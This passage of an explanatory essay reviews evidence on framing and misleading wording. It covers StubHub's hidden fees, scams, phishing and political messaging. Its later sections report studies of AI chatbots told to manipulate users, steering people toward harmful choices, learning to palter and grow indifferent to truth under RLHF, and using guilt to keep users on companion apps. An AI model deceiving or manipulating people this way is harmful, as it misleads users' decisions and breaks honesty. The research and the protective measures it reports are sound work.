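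For about ten days in August 2015, StubHub ran an experiment on several million American visitors without their knowledge. Half saw the full price from the start. The other half saw the price without fees until they reached the checkout, so a $100 ticket would rise to $115 just before they paid.

Visitors who saw the fees late spent about 21% more. They were 14% more likely to buy a ticket, and buyers chose seats that were closer to the stage and cost nearly 6% more on average. A percentage fee adds more dollars to an expensive ticket than to a cheap one, so hiding it makes the price difference between them look smaller.

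Many customers did object when the fee appeared. Of those who reached the last page, 19% of the late-fee group bought tickets, compared with 33% of the others. Total sales still rose because so many more of the late-fee group reached that page. The late-fee group also went back to look at other tickets more often, which suggests that they found it harder to compare prices. The third view would predict this, since a late fee is a form of obfuscation.

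Experience with StubHub's site helped buyers only a little. Showing fees late raised the chance of a purchase by 10% among people who had visited at least ten times, compared with 15% among new visitors. StubHub doesn't seem to have lost customers as a result, since buyers who saw the fees late were slightly more likely to return within a year than those who saw them upfront. After the experiment, StubHub began showing fees late across the whole site.

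These percentages are relative increases, because StubHub kept its actual sales rates secret. On the same scale, government nudges, such as official letters, raised take-up by 8% on average. The effect on ticket purchases was less than twice as large, and it looks dramatic partly because StubHub sells so many tickets.

A similar experiment found no net effect. Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues (2019) studied over 34,000 customers of a German cinema that added a surcharge for 3D films. When the surcharge appeared only at the checkout, more people began a purchase, but enough of them dropped out at the end to cancel the gain. The result differed from StubHub's, possibly because cinema customers have usually picked a film already, whereas StubHub customers have hundreds of seats to compare and may not want to start again.

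Every StubHub customer saw the full price before paying, so it's debatable whether the design deceived anyone. But those who expected to pay $100 held a false belief for a few minutes, and the company profited from it. The attorney general of Washington, D.C., sued StubHub in August 2024 for deceptive practices. According to Deceptive Design, a website that catalogues dark patterns, the complaint covers countdown timers as well as hidden fees.

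### Where the large effects come from

Presentation seems to matter most when it changes what people know while choosing or what they must do to avoid a cost. StubHub's customers lacked a relevant fact when they chose, and Montgomery County's shoppers faced an actual charge. By contrast, readers of a government letter and workers on a bonus scheme generally had the relevant facts, and the experimenters changed only how they described those facts.

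Default options and trick questions both fit this pattern. DellaVigna and Linos left defaults out of their average because governments rarely tested them, but one trial on 1.3 million people did change what would happen if people did nothing. Its two versions raised take-up by 9.4 and 11.2 percentage points, roughly seven or eight times the average for the other nudges.

The effects also depend on who receives the message. *Scaling Nudges* (2025) reanalysed 123 nudge trials and two very large trials of messages encouraging COVID-19 vaccination, and found smaller effects among people who were unlikely to act without a nudge than among those who were moderately likely to. The same tactic may therefore work better on someone browsing for concert tickets, who is already close to buying one, than on someone who gets an unexpected letter about their pension and may not even open it.

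*Scaling Nudges* also reports smaller effects when researchers measured outcomes broadly. For example, a text message might persuade someone to get vaccinated at a clinic instead of a pharmacy, which raises the clinic's count without raising the total number of people vaccinated. This matters to a government trying to raise the total, but much less to a seller, who profits as much from a customer taken from a rival as from a new one. The narrower measure, which shows a larger effect, is therefore often the right one for judging a sales pitch.

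Readers may still read too much into a few famous studies. People remember the StubHub and bag experiments because the results were striking, but an experiment with a similar design at a German cinema found no effect.

### Political campaigns

Politicians mostly use emphasis framing, stressing the considerations that suit them. Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, pooled 138 experiments on political framing. On average, frames had medium-sized effects on people's attitudes and emotions, but negligible effects on their behavior. The effects were also small in the more realistic studies, where people encountered competing frames, consistent with Druckman's findings.

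This makes sense, because voting or giving money takes more effort than changing an opinion about a policy, and people usually vote or give after hearing from many other sources.

In 2018, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 earlier field experiments on voting with nine of their own. Their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising have no effect on which candidate Americans choose in general elections. The experiments tested whole messages, including their facts and arguments, so wording alone is unlikely to have a larger effect.

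Framing may still be useful to a dishonest campaigner. Voters are especially hard to sway in general elections, since most know which party they prefer and both sides advertise heavily. Framing is more likely to work in a referendum on an unfamiliar question or a fundraising email to committed supporters. And a campaigner who only wants to make people angry about an opponent may be content with an effect on emotions.

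### Scams

Many claims about the language of fraud come from studies that collect scam messages and count the persuasion techniques in them. These studies describe how scammers write, but they can't show that the techniques work. If 90% of scam letters set a deadline, about 90% of victims would have answered a letter with a deadline even if deadlines made no difference. To learn whether a deadline increases responses, researchers need to send some people a letter with a deadline and others the same letter without one.

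In 2013, Peter Fischer and colleagues interviewed scam victims, analysed scam materials and posted letters to members of the public. Appeals to authority and scarcity were common in the materials and in the victims' accounts. But in the mailing, neither authority nor the size of the reward reliably affected how many people replied, according to *Call to Claim your Prize* (Wood, Liu and colleagues, 2018).

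For their own test, Wood and colleagues wrote four versions of a prize letter, modelled on 25 real ones that investigators in Los Angeles had collected. Each version either said that the sender had got the reader's details from well-known shops or mentioned only an unnamed vendor, and either gave a fixed deadline or asked the reader to reply soon. The 211 online participants rated how likely they were to call the number in the letter.

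Nearly half (49%) showed some willingness to call, far more than the 5% to 10% the researchers had expected. Neither authority nor scarcity made a significant difference. People who thought the benefits were large and the risks small were much more willing to call, though some may have first decided to call and then rated the risks to fit that decision.

The experiment counts against the common belief that deadlines and big names make scams succeed, but it doesn't rule out a modest effect. With about 105 people on each side of a comparison, it would often fail to detect a cue that changed 10 answers in every 100. Naming a few shops as the source of a mailing list is also a weak form of authority, quite different from a caller claiming to be from the police or the victim's bank.

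In their second experiment, Wood and colleagues asked 291 people to consider a letter with no activation fee, a $5 fee or a $100 fee. Fees made people less willing to call, although about 26% were still willing. Fraudsters may therefore accept fewer responses because they want the money, or because a fee gets rid of people who would never pay, as in Herley's model. The experiment gave no sign that calling a payment a fee makes a scam more attractive than asking for nothing.

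*Why comply?*, by Wood, Hengerer and colleagues, compared an emotional "hot" style of letter with a plain "cold" one. About 38% of people showed some intention of responding, and Wood (2024) reports that neither the style nor the reader's age made a difference. In another experiment, with 281 people, the type of prize letter affected how willing people were to send money. But those letters differed in several ways, including the number of prizes, so the wording may not have been responsible.

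All of these online experiments measured intentions. People who know they are in a study risk nothing by saying they would call, so the 49% cannot be used to estimate how many would respond to a letter at home. Comparing the versions is more useful, if the cues work the same way on people who think the prize might be real.

Phishing allows a more realistic test, because researchers can send people fake emails and record whether they click. In *Susceptibility to Spear-Phishing Emails*, Lin, Capecci and colleagues (2019) sent fake emails every day for three weeks to 158 internet users who didn't know which emails were part of the study. The emails used different persuasion techniques, such as authority and scarcity, and referred to different parts of life, such as health or money. In all, 43% of the users clicked on at least one. Some techniques worked better than others, but the ranking differed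 between younger and older users.

So cues can matter when people don't know they are being tested. But only about 68 people clicked, and those clicks were split among many combinations of technique, topic and age. That is too few to say with confidence which technique is strongest. Clicking a link also takes less thought than making a payment, and many people who click will stop when the next page asks for a password.

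*AI and Retail Investing* (2024), by BIT Canada and the Ontario Securities Commission (OSC), a financial regulator, describes a larger experiment on investment scams. More than 2,000 Canadians divided a hypothetical $10,000 among six investments shown in an imitation social media feed. Some were scams, and the researchers had used AI to enhance some of those. The OSC reports that participants put 22% more money into the enhanced scams than into conventional ones.

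This is a better measure than a rating, because people couldn't use the money they put into a scam for anything else. The money was pretend, though, and people might have been more careful with their own savings. The experiment also compared whole scams, so we can't tell how much of the 22% came from the wording.

### What a small effect is worth

Even a small effect pays when messages are cheap to send, and the government average gives a realistic size for it. If a message reaches 10 million people and better wording raises the response by 1.4 points, the number of extra people who comply is:

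10,000,000 × 0.014 = 140,000

At the average starting rate in the government trials, this would raise the number of people responding from about 1.73 million to 1.87 million. The median effect of 0.5 percentage points would add 50,000 people.

For a scam, the relative increase of 8% is a more sensible guide than the absolute rise of 1.4 percentage points, although nobody has shown that it carries over to fraud. If only one recipient in 1,000 would have paid, a rise of 1.4 points would multiply the number of victims by 15, which is absurd for a change of wording. An 8% increase would turn 10,000 victims into 10,800. If each of the extra 800 lost $2,000, the fraudster would take another $1.6 million, and the new wording would cost almost nothing to write.

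## Whether conversational AI makes wording a stronger lever

Unlike a letter, which puts the same case to every reader, a chatbot can answer each person's objections, and it can talk to millions of people at once. Calo worried that websites would learn each customer's weaknesses and exploit them, and a chatbot seems even better suited to this. But in experiments so far, phrasing meant to exploit a bias has usually added little. In most of them, AI systems persuaded people by giving them a lot of apparently relevant facts, or by giving bad advice to people who thought the system was helping them.

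### How far a conversation moves opinions

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 language models, and then rated the opinion again. The researchers had told the model which side to argue for on one of 707 issues. They measured persuasion as the difference between these participants' final ratings and those of a control group who had no such conversation.

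The average effect was 9.4 points. Talking with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people more than reading a 200-word message it had written (about 9 points versus 6.1). A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversations' effect remained.

These are points on a rating scale, whereas the 1.4-point rise in the government trials was in the share of people who acted. The conditions also favoured the chatbot. Participants could leave after two turns but stayed for an average of seven, or about nine minutes, which is more attention than most voters would give a campaign.

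The researchers then tested what made a model more persuasive:

| Change | Extra persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the initial training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o of about the same size | 3.5 |
| Training open models to imitate successful conversations | 0.3 (not significant) |
| Picking the most promising of several replies, open models | 2.3 |
| Picking the most promising of several replies, commercial models | 0.6 |
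| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

The researchers trained a separate model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the largest predicted effect. This automates what a company does when it tests many messages and keeps the most effective.

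The method also made a small model, with 8 billion parameters and able to run on a good laptop, about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The newest models in these experiments date from early 2025, so current models may be more persuasive, but the differences in training make it hard to predict by how much.

### Facts work better than psychological techniques

Personal targeting, which Calo feared, made little difference here. Some models received the person's initial rating and their reasons for it, and others also received details such as age and political party. No method of personalising added more than one point.

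Hackenburg and colleagues also gave each model one of eight instructions at random. The plainest instruction, to be as persuasive as possible, moved people by 8.3 points. An instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Two techniques from political psychology did worse than the plain instruction: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own moral values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal experience.

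The most persuasive models and instructions also tended to produce the greatest number of factual claims. Across the eight instructions, each extra claim went with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all the conditions, and 75% among models that companies had already trained for public use. But the researchers didn't vary the number of claims by itself. Replies with more claims may also be longer or sound more expert, and either could explain part of the result.

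This looks more like the second view than the first. Someone who hears several relevant facts for the first time has good reason to reconsider. But the model has chosen those facts to support one side, so they can mislead even if they are all accurate, much as paltering does. Nobody can check 20 claims during a nine-minute chat, so people may also take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong.

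Many of the claims weren't accurate either. An AI system rated 466,769 of them and judged 81% more accurate than not. On a smaller set, its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers (r = 0.84). When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, however, 62% of its claims were rated more accurate than not, compared with 78% under other instructions. Picking the most promising replies also made the open models slightly less accurate.

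The false claims may not be what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, it didn't become significantly more persuasive. This was a weak test, since the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all the conditions, inaccurate claims didn't predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The simplest explanation is that a model runs short of good evidence when it has to produce a lot of it, and that listeners can't tell which claims are wrong.

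The researchers also estimated what a campaigner could achieve by combining the best model, instruction and training. The effect would be 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 among people who disagreed at the start. Such a model made 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate, while the average condition produced 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate. The approximate number of inaccurate claims per conversation is therefore:

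- most persuasive combination: 22.5 × 0.30 ≈ 6.8
- average condition: 5.6 × 0.16 ≈ 0.9

### Telling a model to manipulate people

Akbulut and colleagues tested manipulation more directly, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Their nine experiments used Google's Gemini 3 Pro and covered public policy, personal finance and health. In each experiment, participants took a position on a question, such as which of two funds to invest in, and then learned more about it in one of three ways.

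Some participants turned over cards with written arguments that favoured one side. Others talked with the model, which had a hidden goal of winning them over to one side but was instructed not to deceive them or invent information. The rest talked with a version that the researchers had told to use manipulative techniques. Everyone then gave their position again and could act on it, for example by giving up part of their bonus for a cause. The charities, funds and food supplements were fictitious, but participants believed their choices would affect their earnings.

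The table gives percentages calculated from the study's counts. "Changed sides" covers people who began on the side opposite the one the cards or the model favoured, and "grew more certain" covers everyone else.

| Outcome | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: grew more certain | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
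| Finance: grew more certain | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: invested the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: grew more certain | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Talking with the model usually changed more minds than reading cards did, especially about money. Some of this difference may be ordinary learning, because people could ask the model how the funds worked.

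The instruction to manipulate mattered much less. In the policy experiments, the researchers counted replies with at least one of eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, and attacks on another group. The instruction raised their share from 8.8% to 30.3%, but the two AI groups didn't differ significantly on any policy outcome, including willingness to sign a petition (39% and 40%).

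This is good evidence against a large effect, but not against a modest one. The difference in the share of people who changed sides has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so the true advantage of manipulation could be nearly 10 points. The test is also weaker because about 70% of the replies from the model told to manipulate contained none of the eight cues. That count is approximate because another AI system did the counting, and it was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% of the time on a set of difficult ones.

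Elsewhere, the instruction did seem to make more people grow certain about their choice of fund and more people change sides about a supplement. But participants in the health experiments also found the manipulative version more helpful (3.2 out of 5, against 2.7) and more knowledgeable. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that safety restrictions on health topics made the model dull and repetitive. If the instruction loosened those restrictions, the model may have done better because it held a better conversation. The researchers didn't count cues in the health experiments, so the results don't show whether this was the reason.

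Akbulut and colleagues also looked at which cues were associated with changes in belief. People were less likely to change their minds in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to change them when the model attacked another group or sowed doubt about the person's surroundings. No cue was significantly associated with what people did afterwards.

These correlations were exploratory, and the researchers didn't correct for the number of comparisons they made, so some may be due to chance. They also didn't assign the cues at random. A model might appeal to fear mostly when someone is already resisting, and that resistance would then explain both the appeal and its failure.

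Participants' country made a clearer difference. In the policy and health experiments, Indian participants were less likely than other participants to become more certain of their position, but more likely to sign up or pay. Measuring only their beliefs would have underestimated how readily they complied.

### Bad advice from a trusted assistant

An AI assistant with a hidden goal can do a lot of harm without any special technique. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 233 people to discuss imaginary decisions with an AI assistant. The decisions were about purchases or emotional problems, such as a conflict with someone. Each had one good option and three harmful ones, and participants rated the options before and after the conversation.

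One version of the assistant tried to help, a second had secret instructions to steer people towards a harmful option, and a third had the same instructions plus a list of established psychological tactics.

In the financial decisions, about 60% of choices moved to a harmful option after a conversation with either manipulative assistant. For the helpful assistant, the paper reports 28% in its results and 36% in its abstract, but the gap is large either way. In the emotional decisions, it was about 42% for the manipulative assistants and 13% for the helpful one.

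The list of tactics made almost no difference to these choices. With about 39 people in each group making three decisions each, though, the study could have missed an effect of about 10 points. The tactics do seem to have made people more suspicious. In the financial conversations, 29% of people who talked with the assistant that used them mentioned signs of a hidden motive, compared with 13% of those who talked with the simpler manipulative assistant.

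The fourth view explains this pattern best. Participants asked an assistant for help and had no reason to suspect it was working for someone else, so taking its advice was sensible. The assistant also sometimes invented information. Most participants still called the manipulative assistants helpful afterwards. But the decisions were imaginary, and participants might have checked the advice if they had been spending their own money.

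Misleading explanations can work in the same way. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed 205 people 40 exam-style questions each, with an AI system's answer and a short explanation for every question. Thirty of the 40 answers were wrong. In most cases, participants said the explanation was the main basis for their trust, and in those cases they trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones (4.53 and 4.59 on a scale from 1 to 7). When they relied on their own knowledge instead, they rated their trust at 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones.

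The most effective explanations sounded like an expert's and tended to cite research or statistics in a neutral tone. Flattery and emotional language mostly did worse than neutral wording. This agrees with Hackenburg and colleagues' finding about facts. The exact ranking of styles is less reliable, because Fan and colleagues compared 126 combinations of style and had only about 49 ratings of wrong answers for each, so some combinations would have ranked near the top by chance. The study also measured how much people said they trusted each answer, but many might have checked the answer before acting on it.

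*When LLMs Manipulate* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, October 2026) reports much stronger effects of wording. The researchers gave 120 people twelve tasks with AI responses that appealed to authority, urgency, popularity or the common good, or to none of these. They scored each person's "behavioral vulnerability" from 0 to 1. The average score was highest for appeals to authority, at 0.58, compared with 0.22 for neutral responses.

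That score combines compliance with trust and emotional reaction, so it doesn't show how many people did what the AI suggested, and a message that only upset people could raise it. The paper's statistics are also inconsistent. It gives the correlation between manipulation strength and the vulnerability score as 0.71 in one place and 0.90 in another, and it reports that message type explained 41% of the relevant variation, when its own test result implies about 19%. The study is weak evidence against the much larger experiments, which measured persuasion as a simple change in rating or choice.

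Another small study suggests that AI can have lasting effects on moral opinions. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed some moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to change their judgements, and others with a neutral one. The persuasive chatbot made people stricter or more lenient, as the researchers intended, with effects of d = 0.74 to 1.58. Two weeks later, the effects were larger, at d = 1.04 to 2.07.

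Persuasion usually fades, as most of GPT-4o's effect on political opinions did, so a result that grows over time needs a larger test. The conversations also had no effect on how severely people wanted to punish anyone. But participants didn't realise that the chatbot was trying to persuade them and found it no more convincing than the neutral one, so asking users whether a chatbot has manipulated them is a poor way to find out.

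### How training can produce misleading answers

In these experiments, someone told the model to persuade, but a model can also learn to mislead without being asked. Companies often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the training makes the highly rated kinds more common. If raters favor answers that please them at the time, the training can reward pleasant falsehoods.

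*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated online shop. The researchers told the model some or all of the features of three products, but showed customers only the prices. Customers wanted a particular feature, such as a high screen resolution, and the researchers controlled whether the model's information showed that the cheapest product had it.

| What the model's information showed | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed the feature after training |
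|---|---|---|
| The product had it | 88% | 98% |
| Nothing either way | 21% | 85% |
| The product lacked it | 12% | 68% |

The researchers also wanted to know whether the training had made the model wrong about the products or just indifferent to the truth. They asked it multiple-choice questions to find the probability it assigned to each statement, and compared this with what it told customers. Their index of indifference is:

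index = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the probability a model gives a statement and whether it claims the statement is true. An honest model (r near 1) and a consistent liar (r near −1) both score close to 0, because what each claims still depends on its probability estimates. A model whose claims are unrelated to its estimates scores 1. Training raised the index by about 0.29, which suggests the model could still tell what was likely to be true but had become less likely to report it.

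Many of the misleading answers contained no false statement. Liang and colleagues give an example of this, called paltering, in which an assistant says a fund has historically shown strong returns but leaves out its high risk. After training, paltering became much more common, and it became the most harmful of the four kinds of misleading language they studied. Its negative effect on how well customers' choices served them nearly doubled, while the harm from plainly unsupported claims stayed about the same.

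Training a model on customers' ratings can produce misleading language that nobody planned, much like the market Hanson and Kysar described, in which firms keep whatever sells. Whether a model can deceive deliberately is open to dispute, but customers can end up with the same false belief either way. A company that notices the pattern and keeps it is exploiting them.

There are good reasons not to apply these numbers to current chatbots. Liang and colleagues measured the effect of training on two small models from 2023 and 2024, using training that rewarded customers' satisfaction before they could discover what they had bought. An AI system labelled the answers, and people who labelled the same kinds of answer hardly agreed with one another about which ones were misleading. However, the researchers also found more misleading language in several larger models when the models were prompted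 to serve both the user and a company with competing interests, as a shop's sales assistant does.

Emotional wording does seem to change behaviour on companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners. In 2025, the marketing researcher Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 conversations in which users of six popular apps said goodbye. In roughly 40% of them, the chatbot replied with guilt, a teasing hint or another tactic that could keep the person there. In experiments, such replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times, mainly because people were curious or annoyed.

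That multiple is the largest the researchers found, and the base is low because most people who say goodbye then leave. Sending another message also takes little effort. But the result shows why appeals to guilt can be profitable even if, as Akbulut and colleagues' correlations suggest, they don't change minds. An app that earns money from attention gains as much from an irritated reply as from a friendly one, because both keep the user there.

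### What AI changes for fraudsters

AI may help fraudsters more by lowering the cost of conversation than by improving their wording. In Herley's model, scammers gain from sounding implausible only when false leads are expensive. In the earlier example, the plausible email earned more once a false lead cost less than about $5, and a chatbot could handle replies for far less than that. Scammers would then have less reason to put off sceptical readers, and more people would receive believable messages. Testing the model's prediction would require data on what real scammers send and earn. The Canadian experiment in which AI-enhanced scams attracted 22% more pretend money fits the prediction, but it didn't involve conversations.

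Some AI companies try to stop their models from helping with harmful persuasion. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, February 2026) reported that recent GPT and Claude models refused nearly all requests to argue for actions such as joining an extremist group, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. Google DeepMind (2026) has since described an exploratory danger threshold for models that people could misuse to change others' beliefs and behaviour on a large scale.

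Refusals are less useful against ordinary fraud. A request to recommend a particular fund looks like normal marketing, and the model may be unable to detect that the fund doesn't exist. A fraudster can also use an open model without the company's safeguards, and Hackenburg and colleagues showed that even a small open model can become persuasive.

### Whether frames affect AI agents

People increasingly let AI systems choose or buy things for them, so a seller might try to frame an offer for the software. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) gave Jev, a model that returns decisions and probabilities for other software to use, a choice between a sure option and a gamble. With the original wording of a classic framing problem, Jev picked the sure option every time when the outcomes were described as gains and 97% of the time when they were described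 as losses. But the probability it gave the gamble was about 34 points higher with the loss wording. In a reworded problem, the loss wording lowered that probability by about 11 points. Software that uses only Jev's final choice would mostly be safe from these frames, but software that acts once a probability passes some level could be affected by the wording. Because the effect reversed, a seller would find it hard to know which wording to use without testing, although testing a frame on software is much cheaper than testing it on people.

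## What protects people from misleading wording

Each view of how wording misleads people suggests a different remedy. If framing works through errors of judgement, people should slow down or look at the choice another way. If wording leads people to false inferences, someone should supply the missing information. If confusing language lowers resistance, regulators can require plain language and time to reconsider. Sceptics would mostly tell people to check the facts with someone other than the person who contacted them. Researchers have tested most of these remedies, but seldom by measuring what people did with their own money.

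### Thinking harder and reframing the choice

The experiments on query theory suggest that changing the order in which people think of reasons weakens a frame, but probably by less than the headline figures. Almashat and colleagues tried a simpler exercise in 2008 with about 100 young adults. Those who listed the advantages and disadvantages of each medical treatment before choosing showed no framing effect. But with so few people, the study could easily have missed an effect of 10 or 15 points.

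Flusberg and colleagues stress that framing effects aren't inevitable, because people can always reframe an issue for themselves. When the issue is described in numbers, reframing it often takes only one subtraction. But people seldom do this unprompted, or the wording of the disease problem wouldn't still change so many people's choices. Druckman's participants were much less affected by framing once they had read both versions, but the researcher gave them the second one. Printing both versions will therefore probably protect more people than advising them to work out the missing one.

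### Choosing in a foreign language

In 2012 the psychologists Keysar, Hayakawa and An proposed thinking in a foreign language as a remedy in *The Foreign-Language Effect*. In four experiments, people showed the usual framing effect in their native language but none in a foreign one. The most common explanation is that words like "death" carry less emotion in a language learned at school.

A later meta-analysis of 91 experiments with 13,886 people found that the odds of making the less emotional choice were 1.34 times as high in a foreign language. This is a small effect, which would raise the share of people making that choice from 50% to about 57%. Results varied so much that a similar new study could plausibly find that using a foreign language cut those odds by two thirds or multiplied them by six.

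This is weak evidence about framing in particular. Nearly four fifths of the experiments used moral dilemmas, such as whether to push one person off a bridge to save five. For problems like the disease problem, the analysis counted only the choices people made with the loss wording. If a foreign language made people gamble less often under both wordings, the gap between the two wordings could stay the same and the analysis would still show a benefit.

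Circi, Gatti and colleagues (2021), in *The foreign language effect on decision-making*, also pooled earlier studies and found that using a foreign language made people less averse to risk. This is unlikely to protect someone considering a dubious investment. The effect may not occur with real money, though. In a Polish experiment with 281 people, participants gambled about as often in English as in Polish.

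The foreign-language effect also seems to depend on the task. According to the review *Foreign Language Effects on Judgment and Decision Making* (2026), it is strongest for emotional problems described at length and often absent when people mainly see numbers. In *The framing effect in a monetary gambling task is robust*, Korn, Heekeren and Oganian (2018) tested 485 people on gambles with little text and found that the framing effect persisted when the language switched.

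But the same review describes studies in which people judged hazards less risky and illnesses less severe when they read about them in a foreign language. Reading in a foreign language may therefore make a customer calmer about a fraud warning as well as a sales pitch. Someone with a weak grasp of the language could also miss the small print altogether.

### Stating both frames and correcting false impressions

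Giving both halves of a description reduces the effect of wording but doesn't eliminate it. In DeKay's experiment, full descriptions cut the gap between wordings from 24 points to 10.

On a label, a typical figure for comparison may help shoppers more than the other half of the percentage. "75% lean, 25% fat" still doesn't tell them whether the beef is fattier than most. In the basketball study, people who knew what a normal player scores were much less affected by the wording.

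False impressions are hard to correct once people have formed them. In 2014 the psychologist Ullrich Ecker and colleagues gave people news articles under headlines that were accurate but misleading. The articles contained the full facts, yet the headlines affected what readers remembered and concluded. An explanation in the tenth paragraph therefore won't fully undo the effect of a headline like the *Chicago Tribune*'s about the doctor and the vaccine.

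In the 1970s the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) made the manufacturer of Listerine state in its advertisements that the mouthwash didn't prevent colds or sore throats. Belief in the old claim fell, but many customers still believed it. A correction works best when people read it along with the claim, before they have drawn the wrong conclusion.

### Plain language, comparable prices and cooling-off periods

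Martínez, Mollica and Gibson showed that people understand and remember more of a contract written in simpler language. In 2023 they tested more than 100 American lawyers, who also understood the simpler versions better and thought them just as enforceable. This is evidence against the usual objection that lawyers need the traditional wording.

Plain language can't help people who never open the contract. In 2014 Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen reported that only one or two in every 1,000 people shopping for software online looked at the licence agreement. The clearest wording needs to be on the page where people decide whether to agree.

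American payday lenders make small, short-term loans at very high cost. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Adair Morse (2011) arranged for some borrowers to see that the fees on a $300 loan would add up to $270 over three months, compared with about $15 on a credit card. These borrowers took out about 11% fewer payday loans over the next four months. The lenders had already disclosed an annual interest rate, so the benefit seems to have come from giving the cost in dollars, over a realistic period and next to an alternative.

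StubHub's experiment also supports showing the full price from the start. Visitors who saw fees late spent 21% more than those who saw them upfront. The German cinema experiment found no net effect on sales, but customers shown the full price upfront still learned it sooner.

Cooling-off periods let people cancel after buying. American buyers have three business days to cancel many doorstep sales, and EU consumers have 14 days for most online purchases. But when the legal scholar Jeff Sovern surveyed American businesses covered by such rules, they reported that customers rarely cancelled. Some customers were no doubt satisfied, but others may not have known about the right or may have discovered the problem too late. Cooling-off periods also require the buyer to act, and they help very little if a fraudster has already disappeared with the money.

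### Warnings and training

Training has performed poorly in studies that measure behaviour. In an eight-month trial with about 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, some employees received training after falling for a fake phishing email. They later fell for such emails only about 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained employees. Many closed the training page almost immediately.

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) reports the best test of warnings against a manipulative chatbot. The researchers asked 150 Americans to plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation with a chatbot's help. In ten of its 28 messages, the chatbot followed instructions to manipulate the user, for example by flattering them, praising one brand or claiming to remember the smell of bread.

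One group had no protection. Two groups read a briefing on these tactics beforehand, and one of them also had to write an example. In the other two groups, a cartoon dog barked when a separate AI system detected a tactic, and displayed a question meant to make the user reconsider. One of these groups could dismiss the question, while the other had to write a reply before continuing.

| Protection | Followed the manipulative suggestions | Flagged the manipulative messages |
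|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing an example | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Warning during the chat | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warning and a required reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the warning that people could dismiss produced a statistically significant drop in compliance, of 18 points. With 30 people per group, the margin of error is about ±10 points. The briefings reduced compliance by about 12 points, which narrowly missed significance after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that warning people during a conversation works better than briefing them first.

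Forcing people to pause and write a reply added no detectable benefit. Compliance was 9 points higher when the reply was required, but that difference could be chance. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that writing the reply may have distracted people from the chatbot's message. In other research, making people commit to their own answer before seeing an AI system's answer has sometimes reduced blind reliance on the system, so the pause may fail only in long conversations.

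None of the protections significantly improved detection, and 80% of participants flagged no manipulative messages. Spotting a tactic and resisting it seem to be different skills. People flagged the chatbot's claims to human memories most often (14%), but still followed 73% of the suggestions that came with them. A training course that tests only whether people can name a tactic could easily miss this difference.

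Warnings would do less good if they also made people distrust honest advice, and in the most successful group, nearly a third of the warnings appeared when the chatbot had no instruction to manipulate. Poonsiriwong and colleagues measured general trust in AI, which was similar in all five groups, but not trust in the honest messages. The clearest sign that people were choosing better comes from a choice between two hotels. Half of participants without protection picked the one the chatbot praised, which cost more and had lower ratings, compared with 13% of those with the dismissable warning.

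Evidence from misinformation research is mixed. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, which found that teaching people about manipulative tactics in advance helped them tell reliable from unreliable content without making them distrust everything. But in 2024 Emma Hoes and colleagues reported that common measures such as fact-checks and media-literacy tips reduced belief in true statements as well as false ones. Lessons about a specific tactic may damage trust less than general advice to be suspicious.

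### Rewriting a misleading offer

An invented advertisement for an online job-hunting course shows how several of these remedies fit together:

"7 in 10 members found a job within six months. Start free today, and don't lose your $30 credit."

Suppose the first sentence is true. Of similar people who didn't join, 68% also found a job. The course costs $40 a month after the first 30 days, and the company charges the customer's card until they cancel. The $30 credit comes off the seventh payment.

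| Wording | The other frame | What readers may infer | The facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "7 in 10 members found a job" | 3 in 10 didn't | The course got them the job | 68% of similar people found one without it |
| "Start free today" | Pay from day 31 | There is nothing to pay unless they choose to continue | The company charges them unless they cancel |
| "Don't lose your $30 credit" | Earn a $30 credit | The credit is already theirs | They must reach the seventh payment to get it |

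A plain version would be:

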